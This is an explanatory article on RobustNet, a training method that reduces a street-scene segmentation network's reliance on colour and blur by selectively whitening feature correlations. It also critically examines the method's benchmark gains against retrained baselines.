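# RobustNet: reducing reliance on image style in street-scene segmentation

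## What a segmentation network should not rely on

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. A self-driving car can use the result to tell where the road ends and where a pedestrian stands. Neural networks learn the task from hand-labelled street photographs, and they do well on streets that look like those photographs but much worse on others. In *RobustNet*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on Cityscapes, a set of daytime pictures from mostly German cities. It scored 77.5 per cent on Cityscapes images it had not trained on, but only 45.0 per cent on streets in the United States and 51.7 per cent on a worldwide collection. Its training images included no night, rain or snow, and it made gross mistakes in those conditions, such as labelling a partly snowy pavement as a building.

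RobustNet is a training method that makes a segmentation network depend less on colour, lighting and blur, without needing any images from the places where the network will work. Sungha Choi and Sanghun Jung are the paper's equal first authors, and Jaegul Choo, of the Korean university KAIST, is its last author. Choi and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the work at CVPR 2021, a leading computer-vision conference.

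### The task, the score and the datasets

The scores above are mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Suppose that 1,000 pixels show cars and the network labels 900 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly. The true and predicted regions share 800 pixels and together cover 1,000 + 900 − 800 = 1,100, so the intersection over union for cars is 800/1,100, or 72.7 per cent. The mIoU is the mean over all classes, of which Cityscapes has 19. Each class counts equally, so traffic lights matter as much as the road, which fills far more of the picture. A network that misses small objects at dusk therefore loses many points even if it still finds the road.

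In this literature, a domain is a set of images that share a source and a look, such as one dataset. Domain shift is the difference between the images a network was trained on and those it processes in use. Domain adaptation adds images from the place of use to the training data, usually without labels, while domain generalization trains without any images from there. Choi and colleagues grant that adaptation generally scores better, but it requires images from the place of use to be collected in advance, and nobody can do that for every street and all the weather a car may encounter.

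RobustNet used five datasets, and *Texture Learning Domain Randomization for Domain Generalized Segmentation* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) later used the same five.

| Dataset | What it shows | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Photographs from 50 cities, mostly in Germany | 2,975 training, 500 validation |
| BDD-100K | Photographs of varied driving in the United States | 7,000 training, 1,000 validation |
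| Mapillary | Street photographs from around the world | 25,000 in all |
| GTAV | Frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V | 12,403 training, 6,382 validation, 6,181 test |
| SYNTHIA | Photo-realistic computer-generated streets | 6,580 training, 2,820 validation |

### Why covariance came to stand for style

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, layer after layer. Each layer outputs a feature map: a stack of C channels, each with one number per image position, which is high where that channel's pattern occurs. The pattern might be a vertical edge or a patch of green. Write the feature map as a matrix X, with one row per channel and one column for each of the H × W positions, and let μ hold the mean of each row. The feature covariance is then

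$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{HW}(X-\mu\mathbf{1}^\top)(X-\mu\mathbf{1}^\top)^\top .$$

This is a C × C matrix whose entry (i, j) is large when channels i and j rise and fall together across the image. Because the product sums over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where.

That loss of position is what a model of texture needs. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a close relative of the covariance, the Gram matrix, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

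$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel i at position k. They passed a picture of a texture through a network trained to recognise objects and stored the Gram matrices of several layers. Then they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched. The outcome was almost indistinguishable from the original texture. When they started from a photograph of a scene instead, small patches survived and their arrangement did not, a loss of layout that *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) also notes for the same procedure. A year later the same three researchers gave a photograph the look of a painting by matching the painting's Gram matrices while preserving the photograph's deeper features. After that it became common to treat channel correlations as style and to try to remove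 style by removing them.

Covariance corresponds only roughly to style. Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier using only the Gram matrices of the network's last pooling layer. On ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, the classifier's top five predictions included the correct object for 87.7 per cent of images, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. The Gram matrices therefore contain information about content as well as style, and a method that erased all covariance would erase some of that content.

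Choi and colleagues altered an image's colours and blurred it, then looked for the covariance entries that changed most and least. When they sorted BDD-100K photographs by the size of the entry that changed most, the pictures ran from bright to dark. Sorted by the entry that changed least, they ran from crowded scenes to simple ones. Choi and colleagues conjecture that some correlations follow the lighting and others follow the scene, and that slightly altering an image can distinguish them. Their method is based on this idea, though two entries judged by eye are thin evidence for it.

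### Shortcuts, and two ways to depend on appearance

A network's failure when the light changes resembles the failures caused by shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images with the same layout but performs at chance when the shapes move, because it has learned to classify them by location. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over location, and a test set from the same source could not have exposed the difference. Geirhos and colleagues include poor transfer between datasets among the consequences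 of shortcuts.

That description covers two problems that need different treatment. The first is reliance on a look that all the training images share. Every Cityscapes image shows daylight, so daylight by itself cannot help a network distinguish road from pavement. But the network learns its features from daylight images, and a filter that detects asphalt by a certain grey and sharpness works on all of them and may fail at dusk. The second is reliance on an attribute that correlates with the label. If most training images of the digit 3 are red, a network can label every red image "3" without learning the digit's shape. A network that recognises cows by the grass under them has the same fault.

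Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put the distinction into formulas. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, y the label, and z a feature that does not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Let S be the set of such features that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T the set of those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

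They call $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ diversity shift, as when a network trained on daytime streets is tested on night streets. They call $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ correlation shift, as when the training and test sets both contain red and green digits but the colours go with different numbers in each. These terms are still in use, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) sorts domain shifts the same way.

Ye and colleagues compared fifteen methods against plain training on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method scored +1 on a dataset if its result was above the error bar of plain training and −1 if it was below. None of the fifteen had a positive total on both groups. SagNet, which trains a network to ignore style, scored +1 under diversity shift and −2 under correlation shift. Some of these points depend on tiny margins (81.6 against 81.5 per cent in one case),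 and all the tests are image classification, so the totals are a poor guide to SagNet's worth. They still give reason to doubt that a method that reduces one kind of reliance will also reduce the other.

RobustNet aims to reduce a network's reliance on the look that its training images share. It compares the feature covariance of an image with that of a recoloured and blurred copy, and penalises the entries that change. It chooses those entries without using class labels, so it doesn't check whether a particular look goes with a particular class. Recolouring might weaken a colour shortcut by accident, such as recognising a 3 because it is red, but it wouldn't stop a network from recognising a cow by the field around it.

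In street scenes, the two problems can overlap. Choi and colleagues report that both RobustNet and the ordinary network fail to label the sky at night. Brightness is part of the look that daytime images share, but it is also associated with sky more than with most other classes, which may be why RobustNet still makes this error.

Choo's group took up label-linked attributes in the same year. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, build on an earlier observation that a shortcut is usually easier to learn than the property it replaces. They train two branches of a network side by side. One has a loss function that pushes it towards whatever is easy, so it settles on the shortcut. The other is the branch they want to keep. For each training image they compute

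$$W=\frac{CE_b}{CE_i+CE_b},$$

where $CE_b$ is the error of the shortcut branch and $CE_i$ that of the main branch. A red 3 among red 3s gives the shortcut branch no trouble, and W is low. A green 3 defeats it: with errors of 3 and 1, W is 0.75, and the main branch gives that image a large weight. Since such exceptions are rare, Lee and colleagues also manufacture more of them inside the network, by joining the main branch's features of one image to the shortcut branch's features of another.

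They tested the method by training on data with a planted link between the label and another attribute, then evaluating on data where the link no longer helps. On coloured handwritten digits, with exceptions making up 0.5 per cent of the training images, accuracy rose from 35.2 per cent with ordinary training to 65.2 per cent. On photographs of faces, the label was age, and nearly all the young faces were women and nearly all the old ones men. Accuracy on faces that broke this pattern rose from 56.9 to 63.9 per cent, a much smaller gain than on the digits. The method also needs exceptions in the training data. Cityscapes contains no night pictures, so no image could receive a high weight for being dark, and the network would have no dark features to swap in.

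### How far networks depend on texture and colour

The best-known evidence that networks depend on surface appearance comes from object recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, while those of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, matched the texture 77.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose from 22 to 81 per cent, so the preference for texture was due in large part to the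 training data.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. In the hybrid pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object, and it included colour and fragments of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A forced choice also shows which cue prevails when two conflict, but not how much worse a network performs without that cue. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained.

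| Cue suppressed | How | ResNet-50 keeps | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Conversion to grey | 92% | 99.9% |
| Texture | Smoothing that spares edges | 80% | 98% |
| Global shape | Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 28% | 76% |

With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent without local shape, so this weakness also depends partly on training.

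However, the experiment did not suppress texture and shape equally. By the measures of Burgert and colleagues, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Most of the test photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. The 80 per cent figure probably understates the dependence on texture, and it is not directly comparable with the 28 per cent. The comparison with people is more reliable. They lost almost no accuracy when texture or colour was suppressed, while the network lost a fifth without texture and a twelfth without colour.

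In the closest study for segmentation, *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) made versions of Cityscapes that keep only some cues and trained a small network from scratch on each. With all cues, the network reached 65.2 per cent mIoU. A network trained and tested on grey images reached 64.2, so a network can do nearly as well without colour if it never had it. The other networks were tested on the original images. Training on images with the texture smoothed away, which leaves shape and colour, gave 42.2. Training on texture and colour without object shapes gave 20.1, with the successes mostly in classes that cover large areas, such as road and vegetation. Training on edge drawings alone gave 13.4.

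These figures measure what a network can learn from a cue, not what it uses when it has every cue. They also reflect the change in look between training and test images, so Mütze and colleagues converted the test images as well. The network trained on edge drawings then scored 55.8 per cent instead of 13.4. Edges were enough for it to label most of a street, and a change in the look of the input, with the same streets and classes, had lowered its score by 42 points. The network trained on smoothed images rose only from 42.2 to 48.5, still almost 17 points below the network with all cues. A method that suppresses features sensitive to colour therefore seems to risk little, but one that also suppresses features sensitive to blur may discard texture that segmentation needs.

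## Training with instance selective whitening

RobustNet adds a loss function to IBN-Net, an existing network design that already removes part of an image's style. The loss adapts one that Jaegul Choo's group had devised for a different task.

### What instance normalization leaves behind

Convolutional networks usually contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel by its mean and variance over a batch of training images. After training, these layers use fixed averages of those statistics. Instance normalization computes the mean and variance from each image separately, both during and after training. If a dull image gives a channel a narrow range of values, instance normalization spreads them out.

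Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Two at Once*, worked out where in a network instance normalization layers belong. They compared the channel averages of a ResNet-50 on photographs and on versions repainted in the style of Monet. The difference was greatest in the early layers and shrank with depth. When they compared photographs of 500 kinds of object with photographs of 500 other kinds, the deep layers differed most. Instance normalization in the early layers should therefore remove information about appearance and keep most of the content. One variant of their design, IBN-Net, applies it after the first convolution and after each of the next two groups of layers. Trained on Cityscapes, this variant scored 37.9 per cent mIoU on GTAV, against 29.4 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

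In the IBN-Net tests on ImageNet, raising the contrast of the photographs by half increased the ordinary network's error from 24.3 to 40.0 per cent, while the IBN-Net variant's error stayed at 23.6. Higher contrast multiplies the deviations in each channel by 1.5, and the normalization divides them by 1.5 again. On the Monet versions, however, the variant's error was 50.5 per cent, not much better than the ordinary network's 54.5. Means and variances seem to capture only part of a style. Instance normalization treats each channel separately, so it does not change the correlations between channels, which the texture experiments of Gatys and colleagues had linked to an image's look.

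### Whitening, and a loss in its place

Whitening removes the correlations as well. With the feature map X, channel means μ and covariance Σ defined as before, the whitened feature map is

$$\tilde X=\Sigma^{-1/2}(X-\mu\mathbf{1}^\top),\qquad \Sigma^{-1/2}=Q\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top .$$

The columns of Q are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds its eigenvalues. The formula rotates the channels onto axes along which they are uncorrelated, scales each axis to variance one and rotates back, so the covariance of the result is the identity matrix I. Li, Fang and colleagues (2017) used this operation in *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms* to give a photograph the style of another picture. Whitening neutralised the photograph's own style, and a second transformation gave its features the covariance of the other picture's features.

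Exact whitening is awkward inside a segmentation network because it requires an eigendecomposition for every image, and it is hard to pass training gradients back through that step. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of channels, so a layer with 512 channels needs about 512 times as much work as one with 64. *Iterative Normalization* (2019) avoids the decomposition by approximating $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ with Newton's iteration, a repeated matrix calculation, but the network still has to carry out the whitening.

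Cho, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Image-to-Image Translation via Group-wise Deep Whitening-and-Coloring Transformation*, took another route. Their method, GDWCT, comes from Choo's group, and Sungha Choi is an author of both it and RobustNet. Instead of transforming the features, they added a loss that trains the network to produce features that are already white:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DWT}}=\mathbb E\big[\|\Sigma-I\|_1\big].$$

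They applied it within groups of channels, partly because whitening all channels together might discard too much content.

Choi and colleagues found a flaw in this loss. Let $x_i$ be channel i with its mean subtracted, $|x_i|$ its length as a vector, and $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between channels i and j. Then

$$\Sigma_{ii}=\frac{|x_i|^2}{HW},\qquad \Sigma_{ij}=\frac{|x_i||x_j|\cos\theta_{ij}}{HW}.$$

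The loss pushes the diagonal entries towards one, which requires each channel to have length $\sqrt{HW}$. It also pushes the other entries towards zero, which training can achieve either by turning the channels until they are at right angles, which decorrelates them, or by shrinking them. Shrinking them conflicts with the diagonal term, which stretches them.

A fully whitened feature map satisfies both terms, but before reaching that point, training could lower the loss by shrinking every channel while leaving the correlations unchanged. Suppose C channels all have variance v, below one, and every pair has correlation r. Each row of the covariance matrix then adds (1 − v) + (C − 1)rv to the loss, and a smaller v reduces this sum whenever r is above 1/(C − 1). With 64 channels, the width of ResNet-50's first layer, a correlation of 0.016 is enough.

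Choi and colleagues remove the conflict by standardizing first. Instance normalization gives each channel mean zero and variance one, and they compute the covariance from the result, $X_s$:

$$\Sigma_s=\frac{1}{HW}X_sX_s^\top .$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix is now fixed at one, and every other entry equals $\cos\theta_{ij}$, the correlation coefficient between channels $i$ and $j$. Shrinking a channel no longer changes the matrix, so training can lower the loss only by decorrelating the channels.

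### From all correlations to selected ones

The simplest of RobustNet's three losses, instance whitening (IW), penalises every correlation:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IW}}=\mathbb E\big[\|\Sigma_s\odot M\|_1\big],\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & i<j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices, and 𝔼 is the mean over the pairs that the mask M selects. The correlation matrix is symmetric, so the half above the diagonal is enough. Because the correlations also carry content, whitening them can blur object boundaries and make classes harder to distinguish.

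A second version, instance-relaxed whitening (IRW), stops pushing once the average is small:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IRW}}=\max\big(\mathbb E[\|\Sigma_s\odot M\|_1]-\delta,\;0\big).$$

Choi and colleagues tried margins δ from 1/256 to 1/16 and chose 1/64. The margin allows some correlation to remain but doesn't determine which pairs of channels stay correlated. The remaining correlations might encode the scene's brightness as easily as its layout.

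Instance selective whitening (ISW) keeps the form of the first loss and changes the mask. Bou (2022), in *A Study of RobustNet, a Domain Generalization Method for Semantic Segmentation*, writes the mask out in full:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ISW}}=\mathbb E\big[\|\Sigma_s\odot\tilde M\|_1\big],\qquad \tilde M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & V_{ij}\in G_{\mathrm{high}}\text{ and } i<j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

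$V_{ij}$ measures how much the correlation between channels $i$ and $j$ changes when the colours and sharpness of an image change, and $G_{\mathrm{high}}$ is the group of channel pairs whose correlation changes a lot.

### The recipe

Training with this loss takes five steps.

1. **Add the normalization layers.** Replace batch normalization after the first convolution with instance normalization, and put another such layer at the end of each of the next two groups. This is IBN-Net's arrangement, but without affine parameters, the learned scale and offset that usually follow a normalization. Choi and colleagues reason that the next convolution can do the same job. That is not quite exact, because a step that sets negative values to zero comes in between, and a later convolution cannot reproduce an offset applied before it. But they also tried adding the parameters and saw no improvement.

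2. **Train for five epochs without the new loss.** An epoch is one pass through the training set. The correlations need to settle before anyone can tell which of them respond to style. On Cityscapes this takes about 1,860 of the 40,000 training steps. *RobustSurg* (2025), which adapts the method to images of surgery, uses the same five epochs to obtain stable covariance matrices.

3. **Measure how sensitive each correlation is.** Pass each image $x_n$ through the network, along with a colour-jittered and blurred copy $\tau(x_n)$, and compute the variance of each correlation over the two versions. For two values this is a quarter of their squared difference, so the average over N images is

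$$V_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\big(\Sigma_s(x_n)_{ij}-\Sigma_s(\tau(x_n))_{ij}\big)^2}{4}.$$

4. **Choose the pairs to suppress.** Sort the values of V into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups numbers around k averages. Keep the pairs in the lowest cluster as content and treat the other two clusters as style. More clusters would make the lowest one narrower, so the method would suppress more pairs and come closer to the unselective loss.

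5. **Continue training with the selective loss.** Add it to the segmentation loss with a weight of 0.6, averaged over the three normalization layers.

With the full set of terms from the supplement by Choi and colleagues, the total loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{total}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{main}}+0.4\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}}+0.6\cdot\frac13\sum_{l=1}^{3}\mathcal L^{\,l}_{\mathrm{ISW}} .$$

The main loss term is the usual penalty for wrong pixel labels. The auxiliary term applies the same kind of penalty to a second set of predictions, which the network makes from an intermediate layer.

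| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Segmentation network | DeepLabV3+, usually built on ResNet-50 |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 at the start, with polynomial decay of power 0.9 |
| Training steps | 40,000, or 110,000 with several training datasets |
| Images per step | 8 for Cityscapes, 16 for GTAV |
| Colour jitter | Brightness, contrast and saturation 0.8; hue 0.3 |
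| Blur | Gaussian |

The jitter is strong. In PyTorch, the software library that Choi and colleagues used, a setting of 0.8 multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation each by a random factor between 0.2 and 1.8. A hue setting of 0.3 shifts colours by up to 108 degrees around the colour wheel, enough to turn a red car yellow or green. Jitter and blur also serve as ordinary augmentation, along with random crops, flips and changes of scale. Augmentation trains the network to label altered images correctly, whereas the selective loss acts directly on the early layers.

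The clustering step lets the data determine how many pairs are suppressed. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 channels and so 2,016 pairs, whose variances span several orders of magnitude. Since k-means works on the raw values, a few very sensitive pairs can fill the upper clusters while most pairs stay in the lowest. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, describe a related method, DIRL, which measures sensitivity differently and always decorrelates the 30 per cent most sensitive features. Choi and colleagues describe only one selection of pairs, after the fifth epoch, although the features keep changing for the rest of training.

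### A worked example

Take a layer with three channels and a single image. Suppose that its correlations, before and after jitter and blur, are these:

| Pair of channels | Original | Altered copy | Variance | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.09 | Style |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.0001 | Content |
| 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | Style |

For channels 1 and 2, the two values each differ from their mean of 0.50 by 0.30, so the variance is 0.30² = 0.09. There are three variances and three clusters, so each channel pair forms its own cluster. The cluster with the lowest variance contains the pair of channels 1 and 3, so the mask excludes that pair and selects the other two.

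On the original image, the selective loss is (0.80 + 0.30)/2 = 0.55, and the unselective loss is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.30)/3 = 0.53. The selective loss is slightly higher because it averages over fewer pairs. It leaves out the correlation of 0.50 between channels 1 and 3, which the unselective loss would push towards zero even though the alteration barely changed it. If the other two normalization layers gave the same value, the selective loss would add 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 to the total.

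The example also shows that once the method has chosen a pair, it ignores how much that pair's correlation changed. The correlation between channels 2 and 3 fell from 0.30 to 0.20 after the alteration, so two thirds of it remained, but the loss pushes all of it towards zero. Because the loss uses absolute values, it pushes as hard on this pair as on channels 1 and 2, whose correlation changed six times as much.

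### Cost in use

The network needs the masks, the altered copies and the loss only during training, while the three instance normalization layers remain afterwards. Choi and colleagues timed the networks on an Nvidia A100 processor with images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, averaging over 500 runs. RobustNet took 10.43 milliseconds per image, the baseline 10.48 and IBN-Net 10.51, differences too small to matter. The same network with the whitening layers of *Iterative Normalization* took 40.31 milliseconds. The reported number of arithmetic operations is identical for all four, so it presumably excludes whitening.

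RobustNet is faster, but unlike a layer that whitens each image, it does not guarantee decorrelated channels on every image. Its training only makes the selected correlations weak on the training images. On an image of a dark street, the same filters may produce strong correlations again, and nothing in the network will correct them.

### What the method counts as style

The selection is based on the assumption that anything colour jitter and blur alter is style, and that the rest is content. Choi and colleagues simulate domain shift as changes in colour and blurriness. They found that these changes do not harm an image's content, and they expect that other photometric alterations could improve the method.

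The assumption leaves out many of the differences between sets of street images. Jitter cannot add snow to a pavement or raindrops to a windscreen, and it does not move the camera or narrow the street. If snow would change a correlation but jitter does not, the correlation falls into the lowest cluster and the loss does not penalize it. Fog is a partial exception, since it lowers contrast and blurs distant objects much as the alterations do.

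Bou tested the published network, trained on Cityscapes, on difficult images from outside that dataset. In rain and snow it labelled pavements and vegetation better than the baseline did, but it confused a car with the road and pavement in one image and detected cars that were not there in another. At night it tended to label the sky as building. Bou picked the images by hand, so the results show the kinds of error the network makes but not how often it makes them.

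The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because blurring may remove texture that the network needs, as Mütze and colleagues' experiments with smoothed images suggested. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attributes the limited gains of RobustNet and similar methods to this general difficulty of separating features that depend on the domain from those that do not.

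Choi and colleagues checked visually, in several ways, that the separation works. They sorted photographs by their most and least sensitive correlations, and they plotted the covariance matrices of IBN-Net and RobustNet side by side. Most entries were smaller in RobustNet's matrices, but a few remained large. This confirms that the loss acts selectively, but not that the correlations that remained large describe content.

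As a last check, the researchers tried to reconstruct images from the features. They trained a decoder, a network that turns features back into a picture, on the baseline network's features, then used the same decoder on RobustNet's features. The reconstructed streets kept the layout of the originals but lost much of their colour and lighting.

This result fits the claim, but the decoder was trained on the baseline's features, so colour may instead have faded because RobustNet stores it in a form this decoder could not decode. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the selective loss from that of instance normalization, which removes some brightness and contrast on its own. A fairer test would train one new decoder on RobustNet's features and another on IBN-Net's, then compare how much colour each could recover.

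## Testing the network on streets it has not seen

Choi and colleagues tested RobustNet by training it on one dataset and scoring it on four others. In the harder of their two main tests, they trained it on video-game frames from GTAV and tested it on photographs. Nobody has to label computer-generated images by hand, so training on them would save a great deal of labour if the network could then label photographs reliably. All the networks compared were DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50, trained for 40,000 steps. Each score is the mean of three runs.

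### From a video game to photographs

The baseline is the same network without instance normalization or a whitening loss. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

| Trained on GTAV | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary | SYNTHIA | GTAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.95 | 25.14 | 28.18 | 26.23 | 73.45 |
| IBN-Net | 33.85 | 32.30 | 37.75 | 27.90 | 72.90 |
| All correlations whitened (IW) | 33.21 | 32.67 | 37.35 | 27.57 | 72.06 |
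| Whitened up to a margin (IRW) | 33.57 | 33.18 | 38.42 | 27.29 | 71.96 |
| Selected correlations whitened (ISW) | 36.58 | 35.20 | 40.33 | 28.30 | 72.10 |

With the selective whitening loss, the network gained 7.6 to 12.2 points on the three sets of photographs and lost 1.4 points on GTAV. Most of the gain comes from instance normalization, which RobustNet shares with IBN-Net. IBN-Net alone gained 4.9 of the 7.6 points on Cityscapes and 9.6 of the 12.2 on Mapillary. The whitening loss added 2.6 to 2.9 points across the three sets.

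Selecting which correlations to suppress accounts for nearly all of that improvement. Whitening every correlation left the network slightly below IBN-Net on Cityscapes and Mapillary and slightly above it on BDD-100K. Adding the margin helped a little, and selection added another two or three points. This is the paper's best evidence for its central idea. However, the tables don't include a mask that suppresses the same number of correlations chosen at random, so the gain could come partly from suppressing fewer correlations rather than the right ones.

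When the network learned from Cityscapes instead, the selective loss raised its score on BDD-100K from 44.96 to 50.73 and on Mapillary from 51.68 to 58.64, while its score on Cityscapes fell from 77.51 to 76.41. Selection had a clear lead over the alternatives only on BDD-100K. On Mapillary, whitening everything scored 58.90 and the version with a margin scored 59.20. On GTAV, the whitening layers of *Iterative Normalization* led with 45.73, and RobustNet's 45.00 was level with IBN-Net's 45.06. The paper gives no spread for the three runs, so differences of a few tenths are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

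The method also works on small networks designed for devices with little computing power. After training on GTAV, RobustNet raised the Cityscapes score of ShuffleNetV2 from 25.56 to 30.98 and that of MobileNetV2 from 25.92 to 30.86. IBN-Net reached 27.10 with ShuffleNetV2 and 30.14 with MobileNetV2, so the whitening loss added less than a point with MobileNetV2.

Choi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on GTAV and SYNTHIA together. Adding SYNTHIA raised the baseline's Cityscapes score to 35.46, nearly as high as RobustNet's with GTAV alone, and RobustNet's lead shrank to 2.2 points. On BDD-100K, the baseline did not improve, and RobustNet still led it by 9 points.

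### A gain depends on its baseline

Three papers that trained a ResNet-50 network on GTAV and tested it on Cityscapes started from different baselines. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, the baseline is 22.20 per cent in the original IBN-Net paper, 28.95 for RobustNet, and 32.45 for DRPC, a method that repaints synthetic images in the styles of real ones. Choi and colleagues rank the methods by gain, which puts RobustNet first with 7.6 points. DRPC gained 5.0 points but reached a higher final score, 37.42 compared with RobustNet's 36.58. A weak baseline leaves more room for improvement, and better ordinary training might remove some of that room.

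The developers of WildNet, a rival method from 2022, retrained both the baseline and RobustNet with their own settings.

| Trained on GTAV, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, original | 28.95 | 25.14 | 28.18 |
| RobustNet, original | 36.58 | 35.20 | 40.33 |
| *Gain* | *7.63* | *10.06* | *12.15* |
| Baseline, retrained | 35.16 | 29.71 | 31.29 |
| RobustNet, retrained | 38.78 | 35.64 | 40.38 |
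| *Gain* | *3.62* | *5.93* | *9.09* |

RobustNet did slightly better in the WildNet team's tests than in its own paper, but its gain over the baseline shrank because the baseline improved much more. The WildNet team trained for 60,000 steps instead of 40,000, with half as many images per step and a quarter of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights.

The learning rate is a plausible cause. Schwonberg, El Bouazati and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, trained a different network, the transformer DAFormer, on SYNTHIA at four learning rates. Its score on SYNTHIA stayed between 68.8 and 70.6 per cent, while its score on Cityscapes ranged from 34.4 to 42.5 and was lowest at the highest rate. They suspect that large steps erase what the network learned about real photographs from pretraining on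 ImageNet. If so, training at a lower learning rate would have produced some of the improvement that appears to come from RobustNet.

Even in the original experiments, the gain depended on the output stride, the factor by which the network shrinks an image before labelling it. The scores above come from a stride of 16. With a stride of 8, which keeps a finer map, Choi and colleagues report a gain of only 3.9 points on Cityscapes, though the gains on BDD-100K and Mapillary remained near 10.

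In the WildNet team's runs with the deeper ResNet-101, RobustNet scored 37.26 on Cityscapes, just below IBN-Net's 37.68, but it beat IBN-Net by 2.0 points on BDD-100K and 1.3 on Mapillary. Schwonberg and Gottschalk's 2025 survey lists the same RobustNet scores, rounded. The leading methods in that survey average more than 65 per cent on these three datasets, so RobustNet's scores are now useful for understanding the method rather than as a target to beat.

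A retrained baseline can also be too weak. When the same team trained on Cityscapes, their baseline scored 20.67 on Mapillary, while Choi and colleagues' baseline had scored 51.68. RobustNet scored 56.97 in the team's runs, 36 points above their failed baseline. IBN-Net is a steadier reference, and it scored 56.78 in the same runs.

### Choosing settings without the test streets

Someone who trains a network on GTAV for use on real streets has only GTAV images to choose the settings with. Readers can use the supplement by Choi and colleagues to check how that would have affected the choice of k, the number of clusters into which the method sorts the correlations.

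| k | GTAV | SYNTHIA | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.08 | 27.70 | 35.46 | 35.00 | 39.38 |
| 3 | 72.10 | 28.30 | 36.58 | 35.20 | 40.33 |
| 5 | 72.31 | 27.52 | 34.84 | 33.58 | 39.25 |
| 10 | 72.24 | 27.68 | 33.58 | 33.76 | 38.96 |
| 20 | 72.10 | 27.47 | 33.66 | 33.29 | 38.70 |

The published setting, k = 3 clusters, gives the best results on all four unseen datasets. Choosing k by the GTAV score would have given k = 5, and RobustNet's lead over IBN-Net on Cityscapes would have been 1.0 point (34.84 against 33.85) instead of 2.7. According to the supplement, the selective loss beats IBN-Net for every k, but on Cityscapes it scores slightly below IBN-Net with k = 10 and k = 20.

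Choi and colleagues do not say which dataset they used to choose the settings. If they used the photographs, the reported scores are somewhat optimistic, because the test data helped shape the method. The GTAV scores differ by less than a quarter of a point, so they could hardly have guided the choice. The SYNTHIA scores could have, since they are also best at k = 3 and at the published loss weight of 0.6. If the researchers had used SYNTHIA as their validation set, they would have chosen the same settings and kept the three sets of photographs purely for testing.

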